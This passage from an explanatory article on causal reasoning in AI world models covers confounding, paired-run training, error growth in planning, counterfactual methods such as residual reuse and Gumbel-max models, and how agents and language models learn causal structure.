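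|---|---|---|
| Imitate the physicians | 44.2% | 35.7% |
| Plan in the learned model | 47.1% | 25% |

Planning works better than imitation when the records are good. When they are bad, it works worse, because the planner acts on a false conclusion about the drug, while the imitator only loses the benefit of the physicians' knowledge.

Some robots predict a future from the present, then infer which action goes with it. This looks like planning but amounts to imitation. In the version without blood pressure, such a system would predict survival for 44.2% of patients and death for the rest. In the records, 48.6% of survivors and 13.4% of those who died took the drug, so the system would prescribe it to 0.442 × 0.486 + 0.558 × 0.134 of all patients, which is 29% again. Yu proves that this holds in general for systems that sample the future and the action from what they learned. Predicting the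 future may make training easier, but it doesn't improve decisions unless the system compares the outcomes of different actions.

After a few dozen patients, an agent that treats everyone should notice that far fewer survive than predicted. It can still fail to learn from this if it adds the new cases to the old file. Suppose the file started with 100,000 patients, 29,000 of them treated. If the agent treats another 1,000 and 250 live, the survival rate among the treated falls only from 74.1% to 72.5%. The agent would have to treat about 175,000 people before the drug looked worse than no treatment. An agent that kept the results of its own actions separate would see the problem almost at once.

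Other methods correct the model before anyone acts on it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden common cause. This works if different values of the hidden cause leave sufficiently different traces in the proxies, which is again an assumption about an unrecorded variable.

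### Neural networks with a causal diagram

A causal diagram is another way to supply the missing knowledge, and Xia and colleagues show how to build one into a learned model. Their neural causal models are SCMs in which a separate neural network computes each variable. Each network takes the variable's parents in the diagram and some random numbers between 0 and 1, which represent the background factors. Variables joined by a dashed arrow share a random input, so the model can represent hidden common causes.

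Such models can express any SCM, but the hierarchy theorem implies that training them on observational records doesn't determine their Layer 2 answers. Requiring the model to follow the causal diagram narrows the possible answers. To simulate do(x), the user replaces the network for X with the constant x and runs the rest. Xia and colleagues prove that the result is correct, even if the networks don't resemble the real mechanisms, when three conditions hold: the trained model reproduces the observational data, its structure follows the true diagram, and the effect is identifiable from that diagram and the data.

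Such a model returns the correct 25% for compulsory treatment when given the drug example's diagram and complete records. A model given only treatment and survival, with a single arrow between them and independent random inputs, returns 74.1%. The second model has the same kind of networks and fits its data just as well, but it assumes that treatment and survival have no common cause.

To find out whether an effect is identifiable, Xia and colleagues train two copies of the model. Both must fit the data, but training pushes one towards the highest possible value for the effect and the other towards the lowest. If the two end up with the same value, the diagram and data determine the effect; otherwise, they allow more than one value.

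For the drug, both copies should arrive at 25%. An analyst who can't rule out a hidden factor affecting both prescription and survival would add a dashed arrow between them. With that arrow, the records no longer limit how the 71% of the population who went untreated would have fared on the drug. The treated survivors make up 21.5% of the population, so one copy's estimate can fall to 21.5% and the other's can rise to 92.5%.

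With real data and imperfect training, the two copies never agree exactly, so the user has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement. Xia and colleagues tested several thresholds on eight small diagrams, four with an identifiable effect and four without. A single ordinary network would return one number between 21.5% and 92.5%, with no warning that the data allowed others.

### Training on pairs of runs

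A causal diagram is hard to draw for a system like LeWM because its 192 numbers don't correspond to named things in the world. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) change the training data instead. They point out that a planner needs to know how the effects of one action would differ from those of another, while ordinary training only rewards predicting what came next.

Their method starts from a simulator whose complete state they can save, including the state of its random-number generator. They run it forward from the saved state with an action a, restore the state, and run it again with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two futures is due to the action. If z(a) and z(0) are the encodings of the two futures, the effect of the action is

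Δz = z(a) − z(0).

The model also makes two predictions, one for each action, and the "effect loss" is the squared distance between their difference and the true Δz. Suppose a pattern in the background of the image happens to go together with successful pushes. In ordinary training, the model can use the pattern to predict where the block will end up. But the pattern is the same in both runs of a pair, so it can't explain why the block moved in one but not the other.

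A model trained on pairs sees twice as many runs, so it might improve only because it has more data. Resani and Shi therefore compare it with a control that trains on the same runs but treats each one as a separate example. Any advantage over this control must come from comparing the runs within a pair.

Their first experiments use an artificial system with four objects in a ring and three irrelevant variables. An action strikes one object, and the effect passes around the ring. During training, a hidden factor makes the irrelevant variables change along with the action, and the test reverses this correlation. The model has to identify which of the seven objects and variables the action affected directly.

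| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model must choose one entry point for the action | 0% |
| The same, with the effect loss | 0% |
| The same, with the effect loss and a loss on the immediate response | 99.95% |

The first model chose an irrelevant variable every time. The effect loss alone didn't help, because the network could apply the action in the wrong place and still pass its effect on to the right object. Adding a "support loss", which uses the pairs to identify what changes in the first step after the action, worked. However, the successful model also had a slightly different setting for how sharply it chooses, and Resani and Shi didn't run the others with that setting, so the support loss may not explain all of the improvement.

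Prediction error did not reveal any of this. The most accurate model in the experiment had no representation of where the action entered.

The pairs can also show how an effect spreads. With a loss based on which objects respond first, the model recovered exactly the four links of the ring in all three training runs. This depended on observing the system often enough. If two steps pass between observations, "A moves B, which moves C" looks the same as "A moves both B and C". The model could still learn which objects an effect eventually reaches, but not the route it takes.

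For a more realistic test, Resani and Shi trained the published LeWM model further on 10,000 pairs from Push-T. The effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with the control, with similar results in all three training runs. However, this error is a distance in latent space, and each model has its own latent space. When they converted the predictions into movements of the block, the advantage depended on which actions the training pairs contained. The block moved in half of the 10,000 training pairs. On new pairs with typical expert actions, where the block moved only 6.5% of the time, the model's error in predicting the block's movement was 3% higher than the control's. A model trained on natural sequences of expert actions did 13.5% better than its control when tested on such sequences.

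In a third setting, a simulated robot finger pushes a block. After changes to the block's mass and friction, the effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20%. But models trained this way from the start became over 50% worse at ordinary prediction. Applying the effect loss only after ordinary training had finished avoided this decline and still reduced the error in predicted effects by about 13%.

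These improvements in predicting what actions do haven't yet led to better decisions. When Resani and Shi added the paired training to LeWM's planner, its success rate over 600 episodes stayed within three percentage points of the original.

The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A patient or a kitchen can't be reset this way, so two attempts always differ in more than the action. A team that has such a simulator could often plan in it directly. Training a separate model is worthwhile if the model runs faster than the simulator or has to work from camera images, as a robot's model would.

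Because both runs in a pair share the same background factors, the pair shows what would have happened in the same case under another action. An ordinary trial can't show this. Producing such pairs for a real event requires inferring its background factors, which is a separate problem.

### Errors over long runs

Even a predictor that meets all the causal conditions makes small errors, and these add up when the agent feeds predictions back in. Suppose that at each step the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε, meaning that it misjudges the probability of any event by no more than ε. After T steps the difference can be as large as

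1 − (1 − ε)^T.

Yu proves the same bound for two policies that differ slightly at each step. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 18% after ten steps and 64% after fifty. Real errors can also grow faster than the first few steps suggest. Once a simulated run drifts into a state unlike anything in the training data, such as a block halfway inside a table, the next prediction is likely to be worse than the last, and ε is no longer small.

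Planning makes this worse because the agent picks the best-looking result. If a model scores 100 equally good plans, each with an independent, normally distributed error, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average. The more plans the agent compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. When an agent plans from a fixed set of records, these errors also tend to be largest for actions that rarely appear in the records.

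*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measures how far ahead a current model is useful. It tests V-JEPA 2.1, one of Meta's video-trained JEPAs, on sixteen robot tasks that take between 16 and 53 steps. Starting from real images of an expert at work, the model could reliably rank the expert's next actions above random ones only five to ten steps ahead, which is shorter than any of the tasks.

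The model then controlled the robot for twenty episodes per task. When the planner received only the first image and relied on its own predictions after that, it rarely succeeded. Letting it observe the real result after each step helped a little. Giving it nearby subgoals from an expert's run of the same episode, so that it never had to plan far ahead, helped most. But those subgoals contain much of the solution, and a robot facing a new task would need another source for them.

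The common remedies all shorten the stretch the agent has to simulate. Dyna in its simplest form takes single simulated steps from states the agent has actually visited, so errors can't accumulate within a run. Many planners carry out only the first action or two of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again. Predicting less also helps. MuZero doesn't have to reproduce the board's appearance, so errors in appearance can't spoil its plans.

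Frequent replanning corrects errors only if the agent can recover from its first action. If that action deletes the company's only database, the decision depends entirely on the simulation.

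## Simulating what would have happened

The simulations described so far help an agent choose its next action. An agent may also need to ask about an action it has already taken, because a bad result can come from a bad decision or from bad luck. Suppose a boat heads north and an unseen current pushes it 3 metres east of its course. On average over all the currents it might meet, the boat ends up 0 metres east if it heads north and 7 metres east if it heads north-east. Where would it have ended up this time if it had headed north-east?

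An ordinary world model predicts 7 metres, which answers a Layer 2 question about currents in general. This particular current pushed the boat 3 metres east, and if it would have done the same on the other heading, the right answer is 10 metres. A world model that generates random outcomes does worse, because each run draws a new current. The squared error of a single run is, on average, twice that of predicting the average outcome. In the drug example, asking about the particular case instead of the general one changed the answer from 25% to 2.2%.

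The current is this event's "disturbance", another name for an SCM's background factors. To answer the question, the agent has to change the heading and keep the disturbance the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the example of comparing two ways of grasping an object. If the object's mass or friction also differs between the two simulated grasps, the comparison no longer shows the effect of the grasp.

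A simulator that derives all its randomness from one seed, like the one in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, can easily keep the disturbance the same by reusing the seed. A real current has no seed, so the agent has to infer what it can about the disturbance from the outcome, a step called abduction.

### Replaying logged episodes

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber et al., 2018) gave an early demonstration of abduction in reinforcement learning. Its method, counterfactually guided policy search, divides the environment into a "scenario", which contains everything the agent can't influence, and deterministic rules that compute what follows from the scenario and the agent's actions. The agent infers the scenario behind a logged episode, simulates other actions in that scenario, and learns from the results.

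The aim was to give the agent better practice. A model that generates scenarios from scratch may produce unrealistic ones, while a scenario inferred from a log is close to one that occurred. If the model is correct, averaging the counterfactual results over many episodes gives the Layer 2 effect of the new policy, so the method introduces no bias.

Buesing and colleagues tested this method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In their version, each tile of the 10 × 10 grid appears empty 90% of the time, whatever it contains, so the agent has to combine many observations. The scenario is the starting level. A model that generated levels from scratch often produced unsolvable ones, and its estimates of a policy's score were far off. Levels inferred from complete 50-step episodes gave accurate estimates, and an agent trained on inferred levels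 outperformed one trained on generated levels.

This success depended on unusually favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the true rules of the game and let the model train on fully visible levels. Sokoban's rules are also deterministic, so the starting level and the moves determine everything that follows.

### When the same action can have different results

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, took up the harder case in which chance affects each step. They show that even complete knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't settle the counterfactuals. In their example, a treatment can lead to any of four states:

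| Next state | Probability under the actual treatment | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A program could produce these results by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and assigning each state a segment of that interval. Suppose the segments are in numerical order and the patient reaches state 2. The number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, a range the program assigns to state 3 under the alternative treatment. A second program that puts state 4 before state 3 would assign that range to state 4 instead. Both programs give the correct probabilities for both treatments, so no trial can show which one describes the patients.

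The first program's answer is odd because it moves the patient from state 2 to state 3, even though the alternative treatment makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers by assuming "counterfactual stability", which means that a different action can change the result from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here only state 4 meets this condition, so the patient would have either stayed in state 2 or moved to state 4.

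Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this assumption. Each state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, the model draws random numbers consistent with what happened, then recomputes the scores with the alternative probabilities. In the example, the patient stays in state 2 with probability 77% and moves to state 4 with probability 23%. All three mechanisms have the same transition probabilities, but each gives a different answer.

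Counterfactual stability is plausible, but data can't test it. With only two outcomes, it implies monotonicity, so in the drug example with blood pressure recorded, the relatives would again get the wrong answer, 1.5% instead of 2.2%.

Oberst and Sontag use the method to find faults in treatment policies. In their sepsis simulation, 1,000 patients were treated under a good policy. A learning system then derived a new policy from records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the old one, although it was worse, and the average over the counterfactual runs overestimated it just as much.

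The counterfactual runs did help identify individual patients worth checking. In about 10% of the cases, the model predicted that a patient who died would probably have lived under the new policy. One such patient had dangerously low glucose at times when the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model had no information about glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactual was wrong but still useful, because a doctor with the full chart could see the mistake.

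### Why better training doesn't help

*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves a similar result for world models in general. These models usually learn from "factual transitions", records of a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. Each record shows the result of only one action. With enough records, a model can learn the distribution of outcomes under each action, but no amount of such data or model capacity lets it learn how an event that turned out one way under one action would have turned out under another.

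Suppose the boat is as likely to drift a given distance east as the same distance west. In one world, the current pushes the boat the same way on the northern and north-eastern headings, so a boat that drifted 3 metres east on the northern heading would have ended up at 10 metres on the north-eastern one. In another, a current that pushes the boat 3 metres east on the northern heading pushes it 3 metres west on the north-eastern one, so it would have ended up at 4 metres. On each heading, each outcome is as frequent in one world as in the other, as with the earlier inert and reversing models. A prediction of 7 metres is wrong by 3 metres in either world, and any other prediction is further off in one of them.

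The second world is physically strange, but only our knowledge of currents makes it so. The records fit both worlds equally well.

A generative world model, which turns random noise into possible outcomes, can infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it to predict what would have happened under a different action, but training does not determine which prediction it makes. Suppose the model computes the boat's position as n on the northern heading and as 7 + n on the north-eastern one, where n is noise distributed symmetrically around zero. From the observed 3 metres on the northern heading, it infers n = 3 and predicts 10 metres for the north-eastern one. A model that computes 7 − n for the north-eastern heading generates the same distribution of positions and gets the same score in training, but it predicts 4 metres from the same observation.

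More generally, let T_a be the function that turns noise into outcomes under action a. After observing outcome y, the model's counterfactual for action a' is

y' = T_a'(T_a⁻¹(y)).

One can rearrange the noise separately for each action, for example by replacing n with −n, without changing its overall distribution. This leaves every factual prediction the same but can change y'. *Counterfactual World Models* calls this a "gauge freedom", a term from physics for a change of description that no observation can detect. This freedom disappears only if the dynamics are deterministic, in which case there is no noise to infer.

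The same problem affects a video generator run twice from one seed, once for each action. Both runs use the same random numbers, but ordinary training does not ensure that a given number represents the same current under both actions. The two videos may therefore show different currents, even if both are plausible.

To choose between the answers, an agent needs information that factual transitions don't contain. Either paired runs like those of Resani and Shi or a known mechanism provides it. Without these, the agent has to assume something about how actions and disturbances combine. When nobody can verify that assumption, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends reporting uncertainty or bounds instead of one confident trajectory.

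### Reusing the observed error

The remedy in *Counterfactual World Models*, called residual reuse, starts from the observed outcome and adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions:

predicted outcome under a' = observed outcome + μ(a') − μ(a).

Here a is the action taken, a' is the alternative, and μ gives the world model's prediction for each action from the same starting state. For the boat, the result is 3 + 7 − 0 = 10 metres.

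The formula is exact if the outcome is a sum m(a) + q, where m(a) depends only on the action and q only on the disturbance. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome, μ(a) = m(a) + q̄, where q̄ is the average of q. The residual, which is the observed outcome minus this prediction, is q − q̄ and doesn't depend on the action. Adding it to μ(a'), the prediction for the alternative action, gives m(a') + q, exactly what would have happened.

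This calculation requires two predictions from an existing model and no retraining. The agent doesn't have to work out which current occurred, because two currents that cause the same drift give the same answer. The same calculation gave Alice a score of 6.9 (5 + 9.7 − 7.8) in De Lara's earlier additive noise model. *Counterfactual World Models* adds a proof that no other rule is exact in every additive world, and an account of when physical systems are approximately additive.

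A worn actuator shows how the formula fails. Suppose actuators of a certain type deliver 0.9 of the commanded movement on average, but this one delivers only 0.8. After a command of 1, the robot arm moves 0.8. The model's average prediction for a command of 2 is 1.8, so residual reuse gives

0.8 + 1.8 − 0.9 = 1.7.

The arm would actually have moved 1.6, because doubling the command also doubles the shortfall, from 0.1 to 0.2. The formula still uses the original shortfall of 0.1.

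In this case 1.7 is still closer to the truth than the average prediction of 1.8. For a command of −1, however, residual reuse gives 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.0. The truth is −0.8, so the average prediction of −0.9, which ignores the observed outcome, is closer.

In general, if the model's average predictions are exact, the expected squared error of residual reuse equals the variance of the individual effect, which is the variance across disturbances of the effect of switching actions. The "interaction ratio" is this variance divided by the variance of the outcome under the alternative action. Residual reuse is more accurate than the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome if the ratio is below 1, and less accurate if it is above 1. For the actuator, the ratio is 1/4 when the command changes from 1 to 2, and 4 when it changes from 1 to −1.

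If movements in the factual records scatter more widely at larger commands, that is a warning that the disturbance probably scales the command. But equal scatter doesn't prove that the effects add. The worn actuators' movements scatter equally at commands of 1 and −1, where residual reuse does worst.

### When physics makes the effects add

Many disturbances push on a system separately from the action, as a current pushes on a boat alongside its engine. *Counterfactual World Models* calls this having separate channels. The rate at which the state s changes is then v(s, a) + b(s, ε), where ε is the disturbance, and after a short time h the state is

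s + h·v(s, a) + h·b(s, ε) + terms of order h².

The main effects of the heading and the current add together. The heading can change the current's effect on the boat only by taking the boat, over time, to a place where the current is different.

If the model's average predictions are exact and the remaining terms have a typical (root-mean-square) size of at most C·h², the typical error of residual reuse is at most 2C·h². The drift normally shrinks in proportion to h, so for short enough durations, halving the duration halves the limit on the error relative to the drift. The paper also proves that no method with the same information can improve on this rate for all such systems.

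An agent can't use the bound to work out how short is short enough, because C depends on the system and the agent can't learn it from factual records. The bound also doesn't cover the worn actuator, where the disturbance multiplies the command directly, so the error and the disturbance's effect shrink together and their ratio stays the same. It doesn't cover collisions either, because a small difference in a push can determine whether two objects touch.

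Residual reuse also assumes that μ(a') − μ(a) is the average causal effect of switching from a to a'. This requires the same conditions as planning in a learned model. Records from a skipper who feels the current and steers against it don't meet those conditions.

### Results in simulation

The experiments use simulators, which can replay an event with the same disturbance but a different action to show the true counterfactual outcome. The world models predict image features from existing vision networks, and a separate readout converts these into physical quantities such as positions and joint angles. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. The four main simulators simulate a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching robot arm and the transport of a liquid.

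| Prediction | R² across the four simulators |
|---|---|
| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 7–44% |
| Average prediction of the trained world model | 38–46% |
| Average prediction of the true simulator | 49–51% |
| Residual reuse with the trained world model | 86–96% |

The true simulator scores only about 50% because the disturbance causes about half of the variation, and even a perfect average can't show which disturbance occurred. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used the outcome of a different disturbance, so it comes from information about the particular event.

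On a fifth simulator, which models an underwater vehicle, residual reuse reached 71–74% with the same amount of data and 90–94% with sixteen times as much. More data improved the model's estimate of the effect of changing an action, while the correction stayed the same.

The failures also match the theory. When the disturbance scaled the robot hand's commands, the correction lowered the models' R² from 41–42% to about −12%, which is worse than always guessing the average outcome. In a block-pushing task, predictions of the block's velocities were worse than predictions that ignored the outcome, even with exact averages from the simulator, because the disturbance could determine whether the pusher touched the block.

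For a boat in a current with eddies, residual reuse became less accurate as the eddies shrank towards the size of the boat, since different headings then led into different currents. How fast the eddies changed over time made no difference, because the boat would have met the current at the same moments on every heading.

The result also depends on the coordinates in which the correction is made. The 86–96% comes from applying the correction after the readout, and researchers need labelled physical measurements to train that readout. Correcting the image features directly needs no such labels and reached 73–94%. Correcting raw pixels fails because adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

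These predictions also improved decisions made in hindsight. After one action, the planner received a goal that a different action would have reached under the same disturbance. It chose a new action, and the simulator replayed the event with that action to check whether it reached the goal. Residual reuse succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same world models when they did not use the observed outcome. A planner that used the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

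This helps with later decisions only if the disturbance persists, because correcting for one that has passed adds an error to the agent's next prediction. When a fault lasted through three consecutive actions, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance occurred at each step, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4–15 points.

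All of this evidence comes from simulation. The method covers one short transition at a time, so it doesn't yet show how an entire episode would have gone after a different first move.

### Robots that push and grasp

Contacts are common when a robot handles objects, so residual reuse with average effects is often unsuitable. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model for this case. In one example, a robot pushes a red block into a blue one. Had it grasped the red block instead, the two might not have collided, and the blue block would have stayed where it was.

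The model uses what happened before and after the action to infer hidden physical properties, such as mass and friction, and the random influences on the event. It then generates a graph of which objects affect which, and how strongly. To simulate a different action, it keeps the inferred physics but generates a new graph, so a contact can appear or disappear. It predicts the resulting change and adds it to the observed outcome. Objects that neither action affects keep exactly their observed positions.

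Unlike residual reuse, this correction can differ from one event to another. For example, a push may move the blue block if the red one is light but not if the red one is heavy. But the model has to infer the physical situation correctly, and factual transitions alone don't guarantee that it will. Yang and colleagues prove this with two models that have the same outcome distributions but different individual effects.

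They try to supply the missing constraint with a "round-trip" test during training. The model predicts an outcome for another action, infers the physical situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome under the original action. This penalises inconsistent inferences, but a consistently wrong model can pass. The reversed boat model predicts 4 metres for the north-eastern heading, infers n = 3 from that prediction, and correctly returns to 3 metres for the northern heading. The counterfactuals therefore still depend on the structure built into the model, unless training also includes paired runs from a simulator.

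Yang and colleagues also use the model to choose future actions. Their planner compares each new plan with the current one under the same simulated masses, frictions and disturbances. If the results of two equally variable plans have a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many runs as it would under separate random conditions. The planner also estimates how often switching to the new plan would lead to a worse result in the same situation, and rejects plans for which this happens too often. That estimate is a Layer 3 quantity, so it can be wrong even if the model's average predictions are accurate.

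After a failure, the planner looks for the action that would have worked best in the inferred situation. If no action would have done better, it attributes the failure to the circumstances. Otherwise, it uses the better action as the starting point for the next attempt. It keeps the inferred masses and frictions but draws new random influences.

The method assumes that the recorded history contains everything that influenced the logged actions and that the data cover the alternative actions. Yang and colleagues describe experiments to test the method, including one that deliberately violates the first assumption, but report no results. It is still unknown whether the graphs improve a robot's counterfactual predictions.

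### Another use of the name

In computer vision, "counterfactual world modeling" instead refers to a method that extracts information from a video-prediction network by changing the network's input slightly and comparing the outputs (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, 2023).

In *Climbing the Ladder of Causation with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a network to reconstruct the second of two video frames from the complete first frame and about a tenth of the second. To find the outline of an object, they shift a few patches of the image and see which other parts move with them in the prediction. To track a point between frames, they add a small mark to the first frame and find where it appears in the predicted second frame.

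Venkatesh and colleagues assign the reconstruction to Layer 1, the edits to Layer 2 and the comparisons to Layer 3. The tracking method keeps part of the actual event fixed, because the visible parts of the second frame show how the scene moved. But the edits change an image the network receives, and comparing two predictions doesn't by itself make a question counterfactual in Pearl's sense. The method finds objects and motion in a video, and doesn't determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

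## How trained agents come to have causal knowledge

In most successful simulations so far, a person supplied the crucial causal knowledge: a diagram, a simulator that can return to an earlier state, or an assumption about how disturbances combine with actions. It would be more convenient if agents could learn this in ordinary training. But much of that training consists of predicting the next item in recorded data, and Pearl has argued that such prediction can't get an agent beyond Layer 1.

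### Pearl's argument about prediction

In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl described all the achievements of deep learning as fitting a curve to data. He argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that training adjusts a system until it fits some property of the observed data, so a system that refers to nothing outside those data stays on Layer 1. A more sophisticated training objective doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes from what the data determine.

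This is correct if the data come from a world in which nobody intervened. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same point about Pearl's remark that systems in "statistical mode" can't answer causal questions. The remark is true if "statistical" means "observational", but statistics isn't limited to observational data.

A learner can also get interventional data passively, as the earlier network did from medical journals. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone reads about them.

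Pearl has since accepted this for text. Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, asked him whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his assessment. The post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes his answer that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information from the two higher levels. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn by playing that one move wins more often than another. But Pearl thinks that without a causal model, it can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or work out the combined effect of two actions from the effect of each. This fairly describes a program that only keeps a score for each action, but a program with a model of the game, such as MuZero, can evaluate sequences of moves it has never played.

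*Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), a blog post, repeats a social-media summary of Pearl's more recent doubts. When hospitals collect data on a treatment, language models receive only what doctors wrote about the data, not the raw data itself. On this view, a model can acquire people's causal knowledge, but it also acquires their mistakes.

### Learning to solve causal puzzles

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network on a long series of causal puzzles without giving it any explicit information about causality. Each puzzle has five variables, one of them hidden. Each variable equals the sum of its causes, some with their signs reversed, plus a little noise. The network has four steps to gather information. The environment then sets one visible variable to −5, and the network picks a visible variable and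 receives that variable's value as a reward.

Training uses rewards to adjust the network's connections. The connections are then fixed, and the network is tested on 408 causal structures that were not in its training. It has to work out each one within the four steps, so training must have given it a procedure for learning about new systems. Researchers call this meta-learning.

Correlations can mislead the network in this game. Suppose B equals −A plus noise, and A and the noise have equal variance. If we observe B at −5, our best guess for A is 2.5. But if the environment sets B to −5, our best guess for A remains its usual average of 0. An agent that relies on correlations may therefore pick A and miss a variable that is high.

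Dasgupta and colleagues ran three experiments that differed in what the network could do during the four steps. The p-values give the probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

| Experiment | What the network can do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5 | Best possible play using correlations alone | Better (p = 0.00006), but only when the variable set to −5 had a cause |
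| 2 | Set a variable to 5 and see what follows | Network from experiment 1 | Slightly better overall (p = 0.06), clearly better when there was a hidden confounder (p = 0.00001) |
| 3 | As in 2, but the final step reuses the noise from the step before | Network from experiment 2 | Better (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables tied for the highest average |

The improvements appear where the theory predicts them. In experiment 1, causal reasoning has no advantage when a variable has no causes, because observing that variable is equivalent to setting it. In experiment 3, the noise matters only when variables are equally good on average and the noise determines which is better. The network has to infer the noise from the previous step, which is abduction.

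In experiment 1, the network gets only Layer 1 data about each new puzzle and still answers a Layer 2 question. This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the network also has what it learned in training. Every training reward came from a system in which the environment had just set a variable, so the rewards were Layer 2 data. All effects in the puzzles were also linear, and a variable could only affect variables later in a fixed order, so the network never had to discover which way an arrow pointed. In experiment 3, the rewards came from pairs of runs with the same noise, so they were Layer 3 data.

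### Learning from other people's experiments

Unlike the network in those experiments, the agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained did not act during training. It only learned to predict an expert's actions in recorded episodes. Each episode had a new causal system with five variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, was then told to maximise one of them, and took the best action to do so.

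D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any of the training records, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward when told to maximise E. Its choices agreed with the optimal strategy more often than with any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

During the test, the agent set D, saw E change, and so learned that D affects E. It couldn't have learned this from the records, but it had learned the method from them. A follow-up experiment confirmed that watching without intervening in the test wasn't enough. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations that never occurred in training.

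Two features of the records made this possible. First, they contained interventions and their results, so the data were interventional even though the agent learned from them passively. Second, the expert chose its final action using experiments that the agent could also see. The expert's choices did not depend on hidden knowledge, so the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe could not arise.

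Explanations in language can resolve ambiguities in an agent's data. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't learn from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents to predict a sentence explaining each result. When the three features later no longer varied together, agents whose sentences had mentioned shape chose by shape, and those whose sentences had mentioned colour chose by colour.

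A language model could also use this kind of help. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, a written version of a similar game. The player changes features of objects to find out which feature earns the reward, then uses that knowledge to choose an object. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the right feature was always one of the same two. The model could then solve games in which the third feature was right, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

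### A causal model inside a text predictor

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested a network that learned only from text and could not correct itself by experimenting. They generated all 59,049 SCMs of a simple type, with four variables and linear equations whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. They described these SCMs in an invented language with two kinds of sentence. A "data" sentence gives an SCM's name and one noisy outcome, usually after one or two interventions. An "inference" sentence gives an SCM's name, a counterfactual question about it and the correct answer.

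In one experiment, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next word of text about structural causal models (SCMs). For 1,000 of the SCMs, the text contained data sentences but no worked answers. When the network answered counterfactual questions about these SCMs, its estimates of the average were off by 0.016, compared with 2.2 for always guessing the overall average. It did no better on SCMs for which it had seen worked answers, so it can't simply have memorised those answers.

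Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the SCMs inside the network. They trained simple classifiers to read each coefficient from the network's internal activity just after it had processed an SCM's name. In the seventh of the network's twelve layers, the classifiers were right between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the coefficient, compared with 33% for guessing.

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they also tried changing it. They adjusted the internal activity until the classifier's output for a coefficient changed from 0 to 1. The network then gave the answers that would be correct for the altered SCM, which suggests that it uses the coefficients to calculate its answers. However, this is a single example, and they made the change in the third layer, where the classifiers did little better than chance on new SCMs. It isn't clear how reliably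 such changes would work.

This result is also consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The training text contained both Layer 2 results and Layer 3 answers. For the 1,000 SCMs without worked answers, the interventional data were enough because every SCM was linear, and experiments determine all counterfactuals in linear models. The network learned how to derive counterfactuals from interventional data by training on the worked answers for other SCMs. If the text had described a mixture of inert and reversing treatments with identical trial results, no amount of training on those results would have shown the network which treatments were inert.

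In ordinary text, writers often mention an effect before its cause, which is a further complication. According to *CausalNTP* (2026), a network trained to predict the next word can come to rely on the wrong variables if the order in use differs from the order in training, whether or not causes came first in training. The paper proposes training the network so that its predictions for other orders match its prediction when causes come first. The simplest network that does this relies only on a variable's direct causes. But someone has to know which order is causal, so this method also starts from some causal knowledge.

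### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

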